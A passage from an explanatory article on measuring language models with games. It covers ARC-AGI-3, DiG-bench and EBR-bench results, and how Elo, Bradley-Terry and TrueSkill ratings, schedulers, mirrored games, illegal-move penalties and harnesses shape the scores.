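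The player moves through a short string of characters towards a goal, written `g`. On an early level, the player learns that using an object written `n` builds a bridge across a barrier. On the next level, the barrier is three characters wide and the bridge is too short. Standing on a `~` while using the `n` makes the bridge three times as long, but the player has to discover this by experiment.

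If a tester explains n and ~ at the start, the game tests whether the player can apply stated rules. If the tester explains nothing, it tests whether the player can discover rules by acting. If the player goes through the whole game ten times, it tests whether practice helps.

Using stated rules, discovering unstated ones and improving with practice each need a different kind of test. A test of stated rules needs newly written ones, because a model that plays good chess after reading the rules of chess probably didn't need them. A test of discovery has to limit or count the player's actions, since anyone with unlimited tries can press buttons at random until a level ends. A test of practice needs a game that the player starts out bad at and a comparison with a player who hasn't practised. A rise in scores from the first playthrough to the tenth isn't enough to show that the player improved,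 because the player may have experimented in the early ones and only later tried to win.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests discovery through games played on a coloured grid. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last action or clicks on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema*.

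The makers' technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes games whose grids contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and don't rely on conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game serves as a tutorial, and players sometimes pass it by luck. Later levels combine what the player has learned. To limit luck, the makers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although it can solve the tutorial level of one public game once in 355 tries.

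In ARC-AGI-3, a player who gets stuck can restart the level, and the restart counts as an action. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that a restart can't take the player back to a completed level or to the beginning of the game. The benchmark therefore tests whether a player learns from one level to the next, but not whether it improves by replaying the whole game.

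Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the makers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen it before. The makers' claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical person would probably fail a few.

For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. (With an even number of people, it is the count of the slower of the two in the middle.) If the agent completes the level in $a$ actions, its score for that level is

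$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the organisers stop a run at five times the human median. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose that an agent matches people on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and fails level 5. Its score for the game is

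$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{15} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%$$

Only actions count, so a model can think for any length of time before each one without affecting its score. The score measures how much experience of a game the player needs.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. If each game had five levels, an agent that completed only the first level of every game at the human pace would score 6.7%, and all four models scored less than a tenth of that. A simpler method scored higher on different games. In a 2025 preview competition, a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

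ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score on the benchmark in September 2026 was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The games and scoring were the same, so Astra must have been able to work out the rules of nearly all of them. Its lower score in the Standard harness was probably due to information it failed to keep between turns. Its notes were short but precise. For example, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" recorded which cell to click for each control.

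With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. But the human players had little reason to save actions. They received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session and \$5 for each game they solved, so trying something quickly often made more sense than thinking it through. Astra could think at length before each move, but this was expensive. Its 99.9% run cost \$18,817, or about \$340 per game, while ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at about \$13 before bonuses.

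Other leading models soon caught up, but many recent ones are still far behind. These scores, in per cent, come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 (fixed puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 89.2 | 35.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4 | 10.05 |
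| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score about two percentage points apart on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from examples. They score about 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, where the player must produce the examples by acting. This is good evidence that playing can reveal differences that do not show up on fixed questions. The harness may account for part of the gap if only one model had its provider's adapter.

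Training could also contribute. The makers of ARC-AGI believe that companies' training data included many puzzles like those in the first two versions. In one test, for example, Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's colour numbering although the prompt didn't mention it. A company could also train a model on thousands of invented grid games. The makers tried to guard against this by making the private games different from the public ones, but a new game would still be more familiar to a model with that training than to a person.

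### DiG-bench: discovery without pictures

A model can also fail ARC-AGI-3 because it misreads the grid. Battleday and colleagues tested this by rewriting five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games, cleared every level of all five in about as many steps as people. This suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty, though the public games are easier than the private ones. Rewriting a game may also make it easier, because the researchers must choose which objects the text represents.

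The researchers wrote DiG-bench's 70 games by hand as text games and keep 49 of them private. Most of the games offer fewer than ten actions, each a single character. The rules can be quite strange. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them.

Each game has 1 to 16 levels, and each level has a step limit. A player who runs out of steps loses a life, and the game ends when no lives are left. Many games have a creative mode, where the player can experiment without using up those steps. This mode usually starts from a different position, so the player can't simply work out a solution there and copy it.

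In the bridge game, one player used this mode to discover what the ~ does. By then the real level was no longer winnable, so the player let the remaining steps run out, restarted and crossed the barrier on the second attempt. ARC-AGI-3 would have penalised the extra actions. DiG-bench has no penalty for steps within the limit, because its designers want players to set up experiments that don't lead directly towards the goal.

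People and models received the same information: the current string, the level, the lives and steps remaining, the legal actions and the full history of play. The instructions for people also advised them to take their time and use pen and paper.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and Qwen 3.6 27B, the weakest model, won only 1. Together the models won 57, counting a game if any of them won it. Every game had at least one human winner who had never played it before. The players came partly from puzzle-solving communities, and the researchers used their results only to confirm that each game was winnable, so the results don't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

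Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini the rules of each game, including how to win, but no advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, up from 18, and almost stopped using creative mode. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, compared with two before. This is the study's most useful experiment because it separates discovering rules from applying them. Gemini could nearly always plan and carry out a win once it knew the rules, so it must have lost most of the earlier games because it hadn't discovered them.

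The main weakness is that most models played each game only once. If Opus 5 had a 71% chance of winning every game, its total would vary by about four games between runs. A single run also can't show whether Opus 5 has that chance in every game or always wins the same 50 and loses the other 20. Variation between runs hardly affects the experiment with stated rules, where the difference was 51 games, but it makes close rankings unreliable. Cost and time limits could also turn a slow attempt into a loss.

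The researchers sorted the games into seven tiers of ten by how hard they were for machines, so low scores in the top tiers are partly a result of the sorting. Even so, Prime Agent, a system that runs Opus 5 and had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, did no better in the top two tiers than Opus 5 did in the basic harness. Skills or tools that are enough for a system to nearly complete one discovery benchmark may not be enough for another.

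### EBR-bench: playing the same game again

EBR-bench, Epoch AI's benchmark on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, tests whether agents improve with practice. The agents get the rulebook, a database of cards and a map, but they have to find out which objectives count towards the score (out of 21) and how to achieve them.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes runs of 10 or 30 playthroughs. Only the last fifth counted, and the agents were told this, so they could use the earlier playthroughs to experiment. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher, and none improved noticeably over a run.

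Much of the problem was a mechanic called fatigue. Enemies and obstacles that the player hasn't dealt with move cards from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula. If a round uses up one card plus an average of $f$ cards of fatigue, a 24-card deck lasts for

$$\frac{24}{1+f}$$

rounds:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
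|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models had about half as many rounds to pursue objectives as the expert did. They often went straight for an objective instead of first removing the sources of fatigue.

The models also experimented very little with their decks. The main choices allow 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest deck may score twice as much as the weakest. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and at least one model never tried another. Older models explored more, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 trying four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8.

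Epoch AI then gave the agents a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, which left the models far below the expert's 20. The guide was meant to show whether the models lacked knowledge or were unable to use it, and the small gain suggested they were unable to use it. But Epoch AI later wrote a better guide that specified a deck and a series of steps, and the gain was larger. The models could therefore use precise instructions better than general advice, and the first result understated how much a guide could help.

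### What changed after July

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model's score for a run since late July has been the better of its final two playthroughs. Epoch AI also began measuring learning by comparing a full run with a run of only two playthroughs, in which the agent has to score as high as possible immediately. If a model averages 12 objectives after eight practice playthroughs and 9 without practice, its learning score is 3. This is a better measure than the trend within a run because early exploration can't artificially lower the starting score.

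Between July and August, Epoch AI also recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, 13 of whom appear in the results. They had up to ten playthroughs, with a limit of 60 paid hours, and mostly the same information as the agents. The best player reached all 21 objectives.

GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's makers. It exploited a single card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had also exploited the card, but earlier models had used it without realising its full potential. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broader learning than discovering one trick.

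The ban is reasonable, but it may remove an example of learning. The perfect scores alone don't show whether Astra recognised the trick while reading the card database, without any practice, or discovered it during play. If it found the trick in its fourth playthrough and used it from then on, that is the kind of improvement the benchmark was designed to detect.

Even without the card, recent leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. They have also started to benefit from practice. In July, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 objectives higher with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models scored 2 to 3 higher. The smaller gains are less certain, because if scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives,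 the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 1.3.

### How discovery can succeed where practice fails

On ARC-AGI-3, a model could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game within an hour, while models on EBR-bench learned nothing from 30 playthroughs. This is partly because the EBR-bench results came from older models, released before July, whereas the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores began with GPT-6 in September. Much of the progress on both benchmarks came from new models, as Chen also found for *Slay the Spire*.

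But the contrast also appears within a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro discovered enough to win 18 DiG-bench games and all five rewritten ARC-AGI-3 games, yet it didn't improve at *Earthborne Rangers*. The benchmarks' designs differ in several ways that might explain this.

One difference is that a model has less to remember in the discovery tests. Most DiG-bench games fit in the context window, so Gemini could look back at every experiment. In EBR-bench, the harness condenses the history several times per playthrough, so learning depends on the model's notes. An audit of the benchmark by the company Generality Labs found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also show that retaining information can matter as much as working it out.

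Another possible reason is noisy feedback. In a game with fixed rules and no chance, one experiment can show how an object works. The result of a card game depends partly on the draw, so one playthrough is weak evidence of how good a deck is. For example, if deck A averages 8 objectives and deck B averages 10, each with a standard deviation of 3, B will look better after one playthrough with each only about 68% of the time. After four with each, which uses all eight practice playthroughs, B will still look better only about 83% of the time.

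Noise is a poor explanation for the fatigue, however. At 7.7 rounds per day, a five-day playthrough has about 38 rounds, so a model sees more than 1,100 rounds in 30 playthroughs. That is plenty of evidence that ignoring enemies does a lot of harm, and a model could have noted this after the first day.

It is also possible that the models learned the right lessons but couldn't apply them. Battleday and colleagues and Epoch AI both tested this by supplying the missing knowledge. Gemini solved almost all of DiG-bench when given the rules. On EBR-bench, the first guide helped only a little, so poor execution probably limited the scores there. But the two kinds of help aren't equivalent, because the DiG-bench rules describe how a game works, which the EBR-bench agents already knew from the rulebook, while the guide describes how to play well.

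The learning score measures the overall benefit of practice and doesn't separate writing useful notes from using them. Swapping notes between models would help separate the two. If a weaker model improved with the notes Claude Opus 5.5 wrote over eight playthroughs, it could evidently use good notes but not write them. If it didn't, it would probably have had trouble even with perfect notes of its own. Replaying the game with the cards in the same order each time would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from chance.

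## How match results become scores

A designer can give a model an absolute score, which compares it with a fixed standard, or a relative rating, which comes from its results against other models. GPT-5's 37.8% progress in TextQuests is an absolute score, because it would be the same whichever other models took the test. A chess rating in Game Arena is relative, so it can change when a new model joins, even if the existing models play as before.

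A win rate against a fixed opponent is also absolute, but its meaning depends on the opponent. *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses an opponent that moves at random, which can identify very weak models, but good ones soon reach 100%. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), three models beat a random player in all ten of their Connect Four games. Against a tree search, the frontier models lasted an average of 10.3 moves before losing, whereas when both sides play perfectly, each makes at least 20 moves.

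Guertler and colleagues prefer relative measures because such measures have no upper limit. As long as models differ in ability, matches between them can produce a ranking. But if every model improved by the same amount, no rating would change. Adding fixed players to the pool solves this. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) ran three fixed programs against the same language models, in the same seats and with the same random seeds. On the benchmark's percentage score, the random player averaged 0.8%, a player using simple rules of thumb 10.0%, and a search program 44.6%.

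Some scores that look absolute depend on who else played. In Game Arena's first poker tournament, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe, GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. One player's winnings are another's losses, so the ten models' results add up to zero, and the nine models other than GPT-5 mini averaged a profit of about 10.5. Without GPT-5 mini, their average would fall to zero even if they played just as well. Rankings also depend on whether they count chips or matches. Grok 4 finished third in chips but had a winning match record against only three of its nine opponents, because much of its profit came from large wins over weak players.

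### Bradley-Terry and Elo

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A player with three times the opponent's strength should win three games in four. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same strengths as ratings, $R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i$ plus a constant. The expected score of $i$ against $j$ is then

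$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

For a 63-point lead, $10^{-63/400}$ is about 0.696, so the expected score is $1/1.696$, or about 59%. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

A draw usually counts as half a win, so the expected score is not quite the chance of winning. Plomecka and colleagues score draws this way in Game Arena, as does *The Token Games* (2026), in which models challenge each other with puzzles. A score of 59% over 100 games could mean 59 wins and 41 losses, or 18 wins and 82 draws.

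To fit the model, a computer adjusts the strengths until each player's expected total score matches its actual total. The fitted strengths also predict results for pairs that have never met. If A beats B in three games out of four and B beats C in three out of four, A should have nine times C's strength and beat C 90% of the time.

The original Elo system works differently, by updating a rating after every game:

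$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S_i - E_{ij})$$

Here $S_i$ is the actual score and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 32$, a player with an expected score of 59% gains about 13 points for a win and loses about 19 for a defeat. Updating the rating after each game suits people, whose ability changes over time. A particular version of a language model doesn't change, so Plomecka and colleagues refit all the results together, which means the order of the games has no effect.

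A model's rating still depends on which other models are in the pool. Game Arena's pool grew from 23 to 39 models, and eight of the older models replayed their games with an updated harness. After these changes, GPT-5.5's overall rating fell from 310.6 to 283.6, although the model itself was the same. The order of the models changed much less than their ratings. Among the 15 models whose entries hadn't changed, only two of the 105 pairs switched places.

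*CHSM8* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, first rated models by their results against a limited version of the engine Stockfish, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 64,746 games among 20 players. Under the second method, the study's own models rose by about 115 points, and several models that had done well against Stockfish fell. The first ranking had evidently measured partly how well a model handled that one opponent.

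### TrueSkill, teams and roles

A Bradley-Terry model describes contests between two sides. TextArena also has games for larger groups, so it uses TrueSkill, which represents each player's skill estimate as a bell curve. Every new player starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.3. A win raises the mean and a loss lowers it, and the deviation usually shrinks as the player completes more games.

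TrueSkill models a player's performance in a match as their skill plus random variation. With the usual standard deviation of 25/6 for that variation, and no draws, a match between two newcomers moves the winner's mean skill estimate to about 29.2 and the loser's to 20.8. The standard deviation of each skill estimate falls to about 7.2. The winner's predicted chance of winning a rematch is then 76%. The same result between two established players would move their means much less, because their skill estimates would already be fairly certain.

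With four players, TrueSkill treats the finishing order as the order of their performances. This uses more information than recording one winner and three losers, because finishing second is better evidence of skill than finishing last. For teams, it adds up the members' performances. Guertler and colleagues report that TrueSkill reached reliable estimates faster than Elo in their experiments.

Adding up performances doesn't show which player earned a team's win. If two models always play together, their results can't show which one is better. Roles create a similar problem. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model play all eight seats in Werewolf, and the villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. After the designers adjusted the rules, the villagers still won 56.7%. A model that happened to play a villager more often would therefore have an unfair advantage.

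Their remedy starts from each model's win rate in each role. It treats the evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a role. The first two each want the higher win rate in that role, and the third wants the largest gap between their models' win rates. Roles in which all the models do about equally well therefore get little weight. This method ranked the eight models in the same order as Elo, probably because 31,472 games had evened out most of the luck in assigning roles. Its main benefit was separating the top models more clearly.

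### Ten games in one ranking

The current Game Arena framework, which Plomecka and colleagues published in November 2026, combines 147,015 episodes from 39 models and ten games. It weights each result by $1/N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of results in that game, so every game has the same total weight. Without this weighting, Bargaining, with 28,326 episodes, would have more than three times as much influence as chess, with 8,838.

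To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers draw a new set of results at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and refit the ratings. They do this 500 times. The middle 95% of the ratings a model receives is its bootstrap interval. These are the leading models and, for comparison, the last:

| Model | Overall rating | 95% interval | Adjusted cost per turn (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
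| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2 to 431.6 | 27.74 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3 to 368.1 | 7.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6 to 363.5 | 13.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1 to 320.8 | 14.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5 to 290.1 | 24.82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6 to 285.2 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna (39th) | 77.8 | 69.4 to 86.0 | 0.13 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next model by 63 points, which corresponds to the 59% in the earlier example. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score too closely to rank one above the other, but Sol costs about a tenth as much. The cost figures compare each model's cost with the average for each game, so expensive games don't dominate them.

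The top three models haven't played poker, because the poker data stop in early October. The same four models hold the top four places when any one of the ten games is left out, so the ranking doesn't depend heavily on a single game. But that check can't show how the top three would do at poker.

A single rating can also hide very uneven results. Gemini 4 Carbon is first in six games and last in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines between dots to complete squares. Its overall rating predicts a score of about 60% against Claude Fable 5.2, but the two models' ratings for Dots and Boxes alone predict less than 1%. The 60% figure is at best a prediction for a game picked at random from the suite.

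The evaluation cost \$1.438 million. Poker accounted for 72.5% of that but only 20.4% of the episodes. A 100-hand poker episode requires about 258 calls to each model and costs about \$35, compared with \$8 for a game of chess and 56 cents for a round of Bargaining. Poker still has the same weight in the ranking as any other game.

### Choosing which games to play

Google introduced Game Arena with a knockout contest between eight models, but based the official ranking on more than a hundred matches between every pair. A knockout is a poor way to find the best player, because a player with a 59% chance of winning each match would win all three rounds only about 21% of the time. Playing every pair many times is much more reliable, but 39 models form 741 pairs in each game, and many of those pairs are so unevenly matched that further matches add little information.

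The framework therefore includes a scheduler, which works on each game separately. It starts with a target $T$ for each order of play between two models, usually 20 episodes but 100 in poker. As results arrive, it fits a Bradley-Terry model and calculates its confidence that it has the two models in the right order:

$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the estimated difference in strength, $V$ is the approximate variance of that estimate, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Up to 95% confidence, the target stays at $T$. Above that, it falls to

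$$T_{\text{eff}} = \left\lfloor (1 - x^3)\,T \right\rfloor, \qquad x = \frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}$$

with the result rounded down. Suppose that the estimated difference is 2.05 standard errors, which gives 98% confidence. Then $x = 0.03/0.05 = 0.6$ and $x^3 = 0.216$, so the scheduler keeps 78.4% of the target. A target of 100 episodes becomes 78. If 60 have already taken place or are under way, the scheduler requests 18 more. At 99% confidence the target is 48, and at 100% it is zero. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again.

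The scheduler skipped 61.7% of the 384,200 episodes needed to play every scheduled pair to its full target. It skipped too many in the two team games because it counted each episode as four separate results, which made the results seem more certain than they were. In the other eight games, it skipped 61.9%. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 95.6% of their full target, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

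Plomecka and colleagues tested the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. They replayed the scheduler's decisions 200 times with the recorded games in different orders. The scheduler used 24% of the games on average and found the same top five every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly found that top five 54.5% of the time. This is good evidence for chess, but the other nine games have no such check.

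Which games a model plays can affect its overall rating, and the intervals in the table don't account for this. In a simulation, the researchers removed one model at a time and let the scheduler add it back. Each of the top three ended up 61 to 71 points below its original rating. The simulated scheduler stopped one-sided matches sooner than the real one had, so more of a model's games were against close rivals, which pulled its rating towards the middle. If a single strength described a model in every game, the mix of opponents would make little difference. A lead of 63 points is therefore less exact than an interval of about eight points on either side suggests.

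### First moves and luck

The first player won 61.6% of 2,424 Dark Hex games in Kaggle's data. Between equal players, that win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 82 rating points, more than Gemini 4 Carbon's overall lead. Mirrored games, in which the models swap places and keep the same random seed, offset this advantage. If only one of the two games has been scheduled, Game Arena's scheduler can still request the other, even when little uncertainty remains about the pair.

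Mirroring removes the bias from moving first, but it can't make an unbalanced game informative. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win, so two perfect players would each win one of the two mirrored games. Two weaker players who knew only how to win when moving first would get the same result. The models in each pair would get equal ratings, and the results wouldn't show which pair was better.

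In card games, mirroring means replaying each deal with the players' cards swapped, as Game Arena does in poker. Suppose model A receives two aces and wins 30 chips from B. When they swap cards, B wins 24 chips with the same aces. A is 6 chips ahead over the two hands, which is a better estimate of the difference in skill than 30. In Game Arena, accounting for the mirrored pairs narrows the intervals by about 12% in Bargaining, slightly more than in poker.

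The rest of the luck has to average out over many games. Between equal players with no draws, a 40-game match has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 59% result could easily be chance. Reliably distinguishing 59% from 50% would take about 120 games. A rating can be more precise than a single match because it also uses each model's results against all the others.

### Cycles

Suppose agent A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. No set of ratings can represent this, because A would have to be rated above B, B above C, and C above A. If each pair plays equally often, all three agents win 50% of their games overall. The Bradley-Terry model then gives them equal ratings and predicts an even contest for every pair, which is wrong each time. More games would narrow the uncertainty intervals around these ratings without improving the predictions.

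*Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports such cycles among language models in five board games and concludes that strength against one opponent doesn't carry over to another. But each pairing was decided by a best-of-three match, which is so few games that luck produces many false cycles. If three players are equally strong and there are no draws, the three pairings have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so luck alone would create a cycle in a quarter of such trios.

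Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 Werewolf games and found about two cycles per sample among the eight models. The average fell to 0.05 in samples as large as the full set of 31,472 games, and the full set had no cycles. One rating per player therefore summarized the order of those models reasonably well.

Real cycles do occur, as rock-paper-scissors shows, and *CHSM8* warns that its rating intervals are too narrow because one number per model can't account for cycles. The simplest remedy is to publish a table of results for every pairing next to the ratings. The table for the first poker tournament, for example, shows that GPT-5 mini, last in chips, won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher.

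### Illegal moves and time limits

When a model gives an illegal or unreadable answer, the harness may let it try again, play a default action for it, count the game as a loss, or discard the game. Game Arena's chess and poker both allow retries but penalize a model differently when the retries run out, as the first section described. In Werewolf, a model that keeps giving unreadable answers loses its turn. Poker also has a generous time limit of 60 minutes per action.

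An invented example shows how much the penalty can matter. Suppose that model A scores 70% against model B when all its answers are legal, and that B never makes an illegal move. A gives at least one illegal answer in 40% of games. In games of 40 turns, which is about the length of a chess game in Game Arena, that takes only one bad answer in every 79. Suppose also that a default action reduces A's expected score in the affected games to 50%, and that allowing retries rescues nine in ten of those games:

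| What happens after an illegal answer | A's score against B | A's rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| A loses the game | 42% | −56 |
| The harness plays a default action | 62% | +85 |
| A may retry, and loses the game if that fails | 67% | +125 |
| The organisers discard the game | 70% | +147 |

B ranks first under the strictest rule and A ranks first under the other three. The last row also assumes that errors are equally common in good and bad positions. In Game Arena's chess, weaker models needed most of their retries in the second half of the game, when they were often already losing. Discarding those games would remove many of their defeats and make them look better than they are.

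Real penalties can be just as large. In the xiangqi endgames that Chai and colleagues used, Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% of its games in the main condition through invalid or missing moves, but it won more often than most of the other models. GPT-5.5 and five others never lost that way. In *LLM CHESS*, DeepSeek R1 won 32.3% of its games against the random player, and only 62.4% of its games ended normally. When GPT-4.1 chose each move from suggestions by R1 and a smaller model, every game ended normally and the win rate rose to 62.9%. The extra models may have improved the moves too, but unfinished games probably explain much of R1's low score.

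Penalties may also have contributed to Gemini 4 Carbon's last place in Dots and Boxes. It wrote an average of 46,326 tokens per turn there, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may have hit a time or length limit. Confirming this would require data beyond the ratings, such as a count of its forfeits.

Retries help only if the model tries a different move, so the number of retries allowed can also affect how models rank. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) explains that a harness typically adds the rejected move and an error message to the transcript before asking again, and that models are known to get stuck repeating the move. It reports that rejected moves made up a third of all calls in the failed games of one xiangqi condition.

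Testers can avoid much of this confusion by counting illegal answers before applying a penalty. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) does this for positions from the board game Ludo. Qwen-2.5-7B gave illegal moves about 40% of the time, which made its strategy hard to interpret. Qwen-Plus gave them 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would carry a piece past the finishing square. This suggests the model misunderstood one rule, which a win rate alone wouldn't reveal.

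## Harnesses, memorised games and other influences on a score

A score depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model, although leaderboards list scores under model names. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play modern board games and measured the share of opponents that each model outranked. In *Splendor*, where players buy cards that make later cards cheaper, Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33.3% of its opponents with the OpenCode harness and 91.7% with Qwen Code. The opponents, seats and starting set-ups were the same for both harnesses.

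That gap comes from only six pairs of matches and isn't statistically significant after correcting for the study's four comparisons of this kind (p = 0.125). In the main tournament, where opponents varied, the same switch added only 20.8 points in *Splendor*. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well overall under OpenCode and Codex (75.6% and 75.4%), although Codex was 29 points better in one game and OpenCode 21 points better in another. Each of those results comes from 12 matches, so luck probably explains some of the difference.

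Researchers who test coding agents disagree about how much harnesses matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that such comparisons usually lack a second run of the same model in the same harness on the same tasks. In its own tests on hard tasks, no harness led consistently. Researchers who test agents on games could also repeat runs, and credit a harness only with differences larger than those between two runs of the same setup.

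### What the harness shows the model

*LLM CHESS* varied several of these choices. In its standard set-up, the model plays Black against a random player, and at each turn it can request the board, request the legal moves or make a move. It doesn't see earlier moves. These are the scores over 30 games, where 50 means as many wins as losses:

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
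| Board and legal moves in every prompt, nothing to request | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board in FEN notation | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| No legal moves available | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Standard, plus the earlier moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |

The first two set-ups offer the same information, but o4-mini scored 23 points higher when it didn't have to ask for it. Its standard score therefore partly measured how well it handled requests. Without the list of legal moves, Grok scored 25 points lower than in the standard set-up. That is about twice the standard error, so the list probably helped it. o4-mini's 13-point rise could be chance. The standard score is also uncertain by up to 8 points, and if o4-mini was unlucky in those 30 games, every change to the set-up would look like an improvement.

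FEN puts a chess position on one line and uses digits for empty squares, so a row of pawns with a gap in the fifth square becomes "PPPP1PPP". This notation could matter because models read tokens rather than single characters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) explains that a model may read "PPP" as one token but other pieces one at a time, which makes it harder to tell which squares line up. Yet three board formats initially gave similar results with that study's Qwen2.5 model. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) also found little difference between FEN and a move list when training two small models on chess. The format seems to matter for some models and not others, so testers can't assume that any one format is neutral.

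A harness can also give a model strategic advice and information that players normally lack. Game Arena's poker prompt tells the model to follow an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit the opponent. The harness also reveals both players' cards after every hand, even when one of them folded. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues made these choices to keep models from pursuing other aims, such as protecting their chips, and to help them learn about opponents faster. The choices are sensible, but the scores can't show whether a model would choose a sound strategy without being told to, or whether it would detect a frequent bluffer from the evidence available in ordinary poker.

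In Werewolf, the harness sends the complete history until it no longer fits in the model's context window, then repeatedly drops the oldest quarter. A model with a small window may therefore lose an accusation from the first day that its rivals can still read.

### What a larger budget buys

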